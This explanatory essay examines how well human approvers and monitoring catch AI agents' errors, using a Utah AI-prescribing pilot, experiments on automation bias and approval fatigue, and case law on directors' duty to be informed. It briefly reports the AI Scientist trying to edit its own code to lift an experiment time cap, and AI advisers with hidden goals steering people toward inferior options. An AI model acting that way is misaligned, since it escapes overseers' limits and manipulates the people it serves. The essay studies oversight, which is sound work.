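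A medical pilot program in Utah gradually replaces physician approval of each AI prescription with review after the fact. Nolla Health's AI issues initial acne prescriptions to adults through an app. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

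The period of full review can establish only a modest level of safety. If each patient gets one prescription and the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% are wrong. If the 500 prescriptions in the second stage are also free of errors, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Both figures hold only if she recognises every error and later patients resemble the early ones.

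What the weekly sample can detect depends on its size. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, physicians there check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and physicians also review 10% of them, which is 20. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that a week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription is

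1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, so 4% is a reasonable high estimate for p, though a clinician may disagree with a treatment that isn't wrong. The table also uses a rate of 0.1% for comparison.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Wrong prescriptions in 26 weeks | Chance of sampling at least one in a week | In 4 weeks | In 26 weeks |
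|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 208 | 56% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | about 5 | 2% | 8% | 41% |

The sample would probably reveal the higher error rate within a month but could easily miss the lower one for half a year. If physicians recognised only half of the errors they saw, their weekly chance of detecting an error at the higher rate would fall from 56% to 33%.

At either rate, about nine out of ten wrong prescriptions would never reach a reviewer, and the rest would reach one only after the AI had issued them. The sample is useful for measuring the AI's error rate, but it stops very few errors. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the restrictions on what the AI can prescribe rule out most serious harm. The same sample would be poor protection if the AI could prescribe drugs that are dangerous after one dose.

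Sampling would work badly for the finance manager as well. She has one bad pair among 140, so checking 20 pairs at random would give her a one in seven chance of finding it. A rule against merging accounts with different tax numbers would stop that merge, as long as software enforces the rule and the numbers on file are correct.

Tests with known answers can help find rare errors. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a skin condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment. A weekly sample of 20 patients would include one about once a year. A tester could send the AI fifty such cases in a day, and if it handled them all correctly, she could be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than about 6% of cases of this kind. She could repeat the test whenever the company changed the AI, or use the same method on an automated check like Anthropic's. Like planted facts, though, these tests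 cover only problems somebody has thought of.

### Setting limits without full knowledge

The people who set the limits may not understand the work well enough. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board objected that the state had not consulted it before the Doctronic prescription-renewal pilot went live, News From The States reported. The board wrote that each renewal, even one that looks routine, requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions with other drugs. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

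Eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which praised the members' clinical expertise. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching the acne pilot, so the dispute may have improved how the state sets limits. The dispute also suggests that an uninformed official who writes a rule for thousands of prescriptions can do more damage than a physician who misjudges one.

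Some limits also depend on the AI's own judgment. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing clinicians agreed with most of its recommendations to renew. The most worrying cases are the ones it should have passed to a physician but labelled as routine.

A limit is worth little if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe an incident with the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had capped how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the cap, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap instead of making the experiments faster. The developers needed to enforce the cap from somewhere the system couldn't reach.

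Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the tool and the recipient were both permitted, but the file contained rows the user had not agreed to share. Similarly, an agent that may pay up to $1,000 without approval could pay $50,000 in fifty payments unless the company also caps the total.

Limits on irreversible actions are easier to get right because the person who sets them mainly has to know what she can't undo, not foresee every possible mistake. If the finance manager's company holds the first payment to any merged account for a week, she has time to hear from a supplier who notices that something is wrong. The delay protects the company even if nobody opens the 2023 email. But suppliers may get their money late, and people sometimes learn that an action is irreversible only after it's taken. The company can't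 undo showing a competitor its price list the way it can restore a deleted account.

### When the evidence stays private

Another weakness of auditing is that the organisation being audited often controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for setting limits because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and somebody has to judge whether its models have crossed it.

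Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but kept the right to redact what METR published. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

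METR therefore saw the evidence, but its readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have weighed it differently. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be good, since publishing methods for faster AI research could create risks, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

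An auditor with access can still correct what a company tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but its private estimate was just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

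METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. The right to redact evidently didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic in public.

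Passi and Singh argue that organisations should secure audit rights before they adopt an agent, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after a failure. They recommend access to any incident's records, a right to independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the supplier must keep data and what it must disclose. They would also count failures other than security breaches as incidents, which would include an agent getting an acceptable number by the wrong method, as in the fly experiment.

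A large hospital or bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but the finance manager's company probably can't get them from a major AI developer. Smaller customers would need regulators to impose audit rights, or have to rely on auditors who work for many customers at once. Utah has partly done this through its agreement with Nolla, which requires reporting to the state and allows state-vetted auditors to examine de-identified patient data.

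### Who should carry responsibility

Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents, like the loan reviewer with three hundred proposals a day, risk becoming "moral crumple zones". Elish's term, which she used in a 2019 paper, compares them to the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the companies that designed and deployed it.

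Replacing approvals with limits doesn't remove this danger. If an agent deletes something important, the company may blame the user for choosing the wrong settings instead of for clicking "approve". Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, accepts this, saying "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for an expert who decides for himself when to check each step, but less so for someone who kept the supplier's default and never learned what the automated check tends to miss.

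Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between those who build agents and those who deploy them. Builders determine whether a user can trace a result back to the steps that produced it and whether the controls do what they appear to do. Deployers determine whether overseers have the time, training and authority to use those controls, and should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo the work. Under this approach, the finance manager should be responsible for a wrong merge if her screen showed her that the tax numbers differed and she overrode the rule. If the software reported a comparison that it never made, its developer should be responsible. If her employer gave her ten minutes to do five hours of checking, the employer should be responsible.

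The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), whose other parties are the department's licensing division and Nolla, assigns some responsibilities in advance. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. The state relaxes some of its own rules for the pilot but doesn't endorse the technology.

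Making the developer pay for losses also gives it a reason to improve the system. Suppose a $1,000 change to the software would prevent one $100,000 loss. A developer who can pass the loss to users gains nothing by making the change, and the users may be unable to make it themselves. If the developer has to pay for the loss, it saves $99,000 by making the change.

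## What human approvers catch in experiments

A company deciding which approvals to keep needs to know how often approvers notice errors. Ordinary work rarely shows this, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. Researchers therefore plant errors, or secretly choose what the AI will recommend, and record what people do.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest of these experiments mainly tested attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

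Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is a measure of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. But fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the rest, for instance because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

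The automated check that Anthropic has since made the default blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. People and software apparently tended to miss the same commands. Having a person like these testers review the commands the check let through would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

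The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the code wasn't theirs and mistakes would have had no consequences for them. Some may not have understood that the command was dangerous. That can't easily explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, but it may explain why they started so low. The comparison also favoured the software, which is designed to block destructive commands. A person has more of an advantage when a command looks harmless but isn't what she wants. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the check lets its agent work longer without interruption.

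Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This partly answers the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. But users chose which mode to use, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

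The 97% approval rate among real users is little evidence by itself of how carefully they review, but it suggests that the testers' catch rate can't be applied directly to them. If users refused only 13.6% of the commands they should refuse, and nothing else, about 22% of all commands would have to be bad to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is hard to believe. Real users probably catch a larger share of bad commands than the testers did, or refuse many commands for other reasons, such as preferring another method.

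Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean users have become less careful, or that the agent proposes fewer bad commands. The prompts users see aren't a random sample of the agent's commands, because 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or set the software not to prompt them about shell commands.

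The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and the agent can easily write another if the user rejects it, whereas prompts to approve single commands arrive by the dozen in the middle of the work. The contrast is a good reason to ask people about plans instead, but it doesn't show that they catch bad ones. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and Anthropic gives no figures on whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones.

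### Doctors and a classifier that stopped working

Attention was less of a problem in a study where physicians judged one recording at a time and could replay it as often as they liked. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a recommendation on each, and the physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

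The experimenters had edited the AI's recommendations so that they were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording than the sound itself, which gave the physicians another sign that something had gone wrong.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first they did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. Since each sound had only two possible classifications and the AI was always wrong in the last block, they must have followed it 42% of the time in that block. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly about changes in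 the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, as the EDPS recommends for overseers. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that recording an answer first helped.

The physicians' first answers stayed about equally accurate in all four blocks, so they had the skill to catch many of the errors. But they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the system, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

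That may have been quite reasonable at first. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, she should put the chance that the AI is right at

(0.25 × 0.96) / (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.89.

She should therefore defer in any single disagreement, but frequent disagreement should alarm her. She should expect to disagree with the AI in about 27 of a hundred cases if it is 96% accurate, and in 75 if it is always wrong. If the AI were as accurate as she believed, seven or more disagreements in a block of ten cases would happen less than 1% of the time. To have this evidence, she needs to record her own answer first and count the disagreements.

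The gap in understanding was more about the AI than about heart sounds. The effect may differ in size in a hospital, where a malfunction would probably be subtler and a doctor would also know the patient. Reliability always fell in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as the complete failure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

An older experiment measured automation bias by level of experience. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions made every group much less accurate:

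| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped here, though even the best group was wrong more often than not when the suggestion was bad. But experience doesn't always help. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

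### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

In those experiments, people accepted things that were wrong. An agent can also influence choices that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out what caused a result.

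Each analyst used Claude Code to assess an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, whose board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. The analyst had to make four choices on the way:

- whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time or adjust statistically for differences between farms
- whether to assess only the enrolled farms or all members
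- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its side, without falsifying data.

The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance, so reversing that preference changed the probability that an analyst picked a given option by 72 percentage points. The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

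That weaker effect understates the agent's influence, because the earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An approver who thinks hard about her final decision may still let the agent make the choices that determine it. For example, the finance manager could examine every pair on her list without ever questioning the matching method that produced it.

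The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Requarth describes a similar case in which a manipulated listing price shifted estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it. Asking people how much they relied on AI therefore doesn't fully measure its influence, as Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

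None of the analysts made a mistake merely by following the agent, since both options were reasonable. Someone with no strong view loses little by taking an adviser's suggestion. The cases where the analyst had already taken a side are more worrying. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% switched, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement increased switching by 53 percentage points. The agent's arguments may have been good, but the option it argued for was chosen at random.

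The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. But only 11 people worked without AI, so the percentages represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Those 11 had also chosen to work that way, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, an approver who sees fewer errors could easily give her own judgment too much credit for the improvement.

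The experiment has other limits. No one's farm was at stake, and real agents may argue less firmly for one side than these did. KIberblick notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But unlike the tester study, this one gave Anthropic no obvious commercial advantage, and an effect of 72 points is too large for details of the analysis to explain.

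Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two kinds of adviser had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. Preference for the inferior option rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called one kind of misleading adviser helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The participants were ordinary people choosing fitness trackers and handling arguments with friends, so the figures may not apply to professionals. But they suggest that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI shares their aims.

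Requarth cites a 2026 study in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's opinions while they wrote essays on contentious issues. Warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference. So the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act asks for may achieve less than lawmakers hoped.

IT之家 reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest two remedies. An agent could present the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first looks weak by itself, since 60% of analysts abandoned a position they had already taken, and the physicians who answered first also gave way. Presenting both sides seems more promising, because it gives the user reasons to hesitate as well as to agree.

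### Reviewers who resisted, and work that held up

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested whether an AI helped five cardiologists diagnose a narrowed heart valve. None of them consistently accepted its recommendations. With the AI, their combined score rose only from 0.865 to 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the increase could be chance. Those who accepted more recommendations generally improved more, so some of the cardiologists would apparently have done better to accept more of them.

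An AI can also improve people's work overall even if automation bias causes a few new errors, so counting only those errors can lead a hospital to reject a useful tool. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports, with and without an AI. With the AI, 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) went from right to wrong, but their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, a drop about twice as large as the 33 new errors.

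The best evidence from ordinary work comes from the software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Output per developer there roughly doubled, but the share of changes later reversed did not rise. Unlike the paid testers, these reviewers were responsible for software their company depended on. The result is evidence against the idea that overloaded reviewers let everything through. It doesn't establish how much the human reviewers contributed, because some of the checking was automated and developers reverse a bad change only if somebody notices that it is bad.

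The UK AI Security Institute reported a case in 2026 in which a human reviewer refused a harmful contribution from an AI agent. This shows that human review can stop an agent's harmful contribution, though a single case can't establish how often it does.

### Conditions that help

People seem to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common:

| Experiment | Share of items with an error | How often people avoided the error |
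|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Schlicker and colleagues' physicians, last ten recordings | 100% | 58% |

The tasks and people differ too much for this pattern to be more than a hint. If it is real, experiments with many errors overstate what an approver will catch in a job where nearly every proposal is sound. Employers could plant extra errors, as Yin and colleagues and the EDPS suggest. They could also send people fewer requests to reduce fatigue, but the testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which suggests that this wouldn't be enough.

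Better information also helps. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is the clearest test of the access gap, because they changed what reviewers saw while keeping the requests the same. However, their volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and someone busy with other work may not read even a very good approval screen.

An approver should also see the choices that shape a result while she can still change them. Turner suggests instructing an AI assistant to state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusions. In the farming example, four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run them all. If 15 put the benefit above the board's threshold, the agent's preferences hardly matter. If only eight do, the board should know that its decision depends on how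 the analyst chose to measure productivity.

Some of the work has to stay with people who could do it themselves. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill used the same agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even when this meant leaving some of the test unfinished. The group was small, and people chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Still, an employer who judges staff by how much they complete would discourage the way the experts worked.

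Finally, individual approvers shouldn't have to discover that a system has stopped working. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do this, with tools that track results across many patients. Even a small test can be enough. Suppose a hospital gave the heart-sound AI ten recordings whose correct classification it already knew. If the AI were really 96% accurate, it would get four or more wrong in fewer than one in 2,000 such tests. The AI in the experiment got four wrong in its second block of ten, so the hospital could have withdrawn it twenty recordings before the end.

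## What directors must understand before they approve

Courts have had to decide how much company directors ought to have understood before approving something. Researchers can use experiments to count the errors that approvers miss, but not to settle that question. Most large boards include non-executive directors, who aren't part of the management that the board supervises. They may meet only eight or ten times a year, yet they approve mergers and accounts that full-time managers have worked on for months. Those managers also write most of the board pack, the papers that directors receive before a meeting. When an approval turns out badly, shareholders, liquidators or regulators may sue, and a judge has to decide whether the directors did enough.

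The judge applies the duty of care, which legally requires a director to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in that position. A director can meet this duty while knowing far less than the managers do, and even if the decision turns out to be disastrous.

### A company sold in two hours

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case about an uninformed approval. Trans Union, which leased railway cars, had more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, privately suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker that he buy the company for $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had worked out what a buyer could borrow and then largely repay from the company's own cash within five years, but he hadn't estimated what Trans Union was worth.

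Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on a Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. He told his senior managers about the proposed sale an hour beforehand, and nearly all of them opposed it. He then spoke to the directors for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, said that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range. After about two hours, the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

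Of Trans Union's five outside directors, four were chief executives and the fifth was a former business school dean. The directors were capable and knew the company's business and finances well, but they knew almost nothing about the proposal in front of them.

Their main defence was the business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess a business decision made in good faith and on an informed basis. Delaware courts presume that directors met these conditions, and anyone challenging the decision must prove otherwise. To count as informed, directors must have considered all the important information reasonably available to them before deciding. The rule's protection therefore depends on how directors reached a decision, not on how it turned out. The Supreme Court of Delaware found that the board had been grossly negligent, so the rule did not protect it.

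The judges focused on the questions the directors did not ask. No director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours that remained. Nobody found out where Van Gorkom had got the figure. Romans would have told them that his own study was rough and only concerned whether a buyer could finance the purchase. He would probably have added that senior managers thought the price too low. A few minutes of questions could have been worth a great deal to shareholders, since a price of $60 would have brought them another $63 million on about 12.5 million shares.

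The directors also argued that the market would check the price for them, because another bidder could offer more in the following months. But the agreement barred Trans Union from looking for other bidders or giving them private information. The directors also could not rely on what they learned after approving the sale to show that they had been informed when they approved it. A later check can make an approval safer, but the approver has to make sure the check can work.

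The court didn't require the board to hire an outside valuer, and it accepted that insiders are often better at valuing their own company. The directors could have relied on their chairman's opinion if it had a sound basis, but they had to find out what it was based on. The finance manager likewise has to find out where her agent's precise figure, "similarity above 0.85", came from.

### Signing, supervising and reading

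*Re D'Jan of London*, an English case from 1993, concerned a much simpler document. An insurance broker filled in a form for Mr D'Jan, who ran a small company and held 99 of its 100 shares. One answer wrongly stated that he had never been a director of a company that went into liquidation. Mr D'Jan signed the form without reading it. When a fire destroyed £174,000 of stock, the insurer refused to pay because of the false answer.

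The judge, Lord Justice Hoffmann, accepted that busy directors often sign things unread but held that D'Jan had been negligent. He didn't think directors must read every word they sign, and said a director might be excused for not reading sixty pages of legal prose if his solicitor assured him that they reflected the board's instructions. But this form asked a few easy questions, and D'Jan was the best person to answer them. An approver's duty to read therefore depends partly on what she knows that the preparer doesn't.

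Hoffmann measured D'Jan against a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and skill that the job normally requires, plus any extra that D'Jan had. This two-part standard, now in section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, means that directors can't plead inexperience and must use any extra expertise they have.

*Re Barings (No 5)* (1999) applied a similar idea to supervision over a longer period. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million and hid the losses. He controlled both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. His superiors believed he was making large profits at almost no risk from small price differences between two exchanges, and the London office kept sending him money. The judge, Jonathan Parker, disqualified three former Barings directors from running companies.

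Parker held that directors have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job properly. They may delegate work and, within reason, trust the people who do it, but they must still supervise them. How closely they must supervise depends on the case. In Barings, large profits from a supposedly riskless trade were a warning, but only to someone who understood the trade well enough to find them odd. A director can't acquire that understanding in the hour before a vote, just as Bainbridge's plant operators couldn't take over an unfamiliar process when the alarm rang.

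In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the directors had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. In September 2007, seven directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres, approved its annual accounts. The accounts wrongly listed short-term debt as long-term, about A$1.5 billion for the main group and about A$500 million for its retail arm. The main group's accounts also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that it had given after the end of the financial year. An investor reading the accounts would have badly underestimated how much Centro might soon have to pay.

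The judge, John Middleton, called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested they were dishonest. They had an audit committee and a finance department, but they still breached their duty. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees from their other board work, and the accounting wasn't complicated. A debt is generally "current" if the company must pay it within twelve months. If they had compared the accounts with what they knew, they would have seen that something was wrong and asked about it.

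Middleton accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, and he didn't expect them to have "infinite knowledge or ability". But each director must read and understand the accounts before approving them, because the law requires directors to give that approval personally. He rejected the volume and complexity of their papers as an excuse, since a board can control what it receives. The same court considered the problem again in 2026, in a case about the casino company Star Entertainment.

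The Centro case is encouraging for approvers who know less than the people they oversee. Centro's managers knew far more about its finances than the directors did, but the directors had enough information to catch the most serious error in the accounts. They missed it because they were inattentive, and more disclosure from the managers might not have helped.

### When a director may rely on others

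Directors cannot check everything themselves, so the law sets out when they may rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

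Trans Union's directors tried to rely on this section and failed. Van Gorkom had described an agreement he had never read, and Romans's study was not designed to value the company. The Supreme Court of Delaware held that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". An approver should therefore check whether a report answers the question she has to decide. For example, an assurance that an agent tested a program doesn't help her decide whether the company needs the program.

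Directors in Australia have to do a little more. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if she acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. What that assessment involves depends on her knowledge of the company and the company's complexity. The advice must come from a suitable source, such as an employee she reasonably believes to be reliable and competent, or a professional working within their field. According to a law article by Byrne, lawmakers introduced this section in 1999 to help company officers. Section 190 covers a director's responsibility for people to whom she has delegated her powers.

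Courts do accept this defence. The law firm Holding Redlich describes a case in which Australia's corporate regulator sued a director, Mr Ryan, who had followed advice from the law firm MinterEllison. The regulator argued that the advice rested on assumptions he knew to be wrong, or had deliberately avoided checking. The court found that he had relied on the advice in good faith after assessing it for himself. Directors may still rely on managers and advisers after *Healey*, unless they ought to know that the work is inaccurate, according to another law firm, Johnson Winter Slattery.

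Germany has the most detailed test. The company Ision wanted to issue new shares in an unusual way. It had borrowed some of its own shares, and the lender would pay for the new ones by giving up the right to get the borrowed ones back. Ision's management board asked a law firm whether this was legal, was told that it was, and went ahead. The advice was wrong. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the claim against the board and set out what directors must do to escape liability when they follow bad legal advice. Strohn (2012), in *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, explains the conditions:

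- The director must give the adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and all the necessary documents.
- The adviser must be independent and professionally qualified to answer the particular question.
- The director must carefully check whether the advice is plausible.

A director who doesn't show her adviser a document because she wrongly thinks it unimportant will rarely be excused, so she should discuss with him what he needs to see. The adviser also needs the right speciality. A lawyer who mainly handles apartment leases can't give reliable advice on a difficult question about shares.

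Independence is harder to judge. Strohn argues that a lawyer who drafted a contract can't also check it, because he will want to show that his work was sound. If a second adviser then finds a fault, the director can't simply go back to the first adviser's more convenient opinion. According to Mondaq, a regional court in Munich has accepted that a company's own lawyers can generally qualify as independent. But Strohn points out that much depends on what the director asks them. They are free to give any answer if she asks how the company could legally carry out a transaction, but if the board has already settled on a plan and asks them to confirm that it is legal, they know which answer the board wants.

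The plausibility check is meant for someone who couldn't have written the advice. The director must read it thoroughly and ask herself whether, as a layperson, she understands the reasoning and finds it convincing. Advice isn't plausible if it contradicts itself, is obviously superficial, ignores higher court rulings, or favours one of several competing interests without saying why. If it runs to hundreds of pages, she should ask for a summary, because too much information can defeat its purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) notes that the advice must also be in writing, though Strohn thinks an exception might apply when a decision is urgent through no fault of the director's.

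A director who does all this isn't liable if the advice was wrong, even if the adviser was at fault. In an earlier case, a managing director asked an auditor whether his company was insolvent and made payments because the auditor said it wasn't. The auditor was wrong, but the court dismissed the claim against the director.

For someone approving an AI's work, the ISION conditions mean that an independent source must also have the facts. But lawmakers and courts developed all these rules for human advisers, and whether a director may rely on an AI in the same way is a separate question.

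### Making sure that problems reach the board

A director can read everything in her board pack and still not learn of the company's worst problem. Delaware's Court of Chancery addressed this in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders claimed that the directors should have prevented this. In deciding whether to approve a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for reporting such problems to them.

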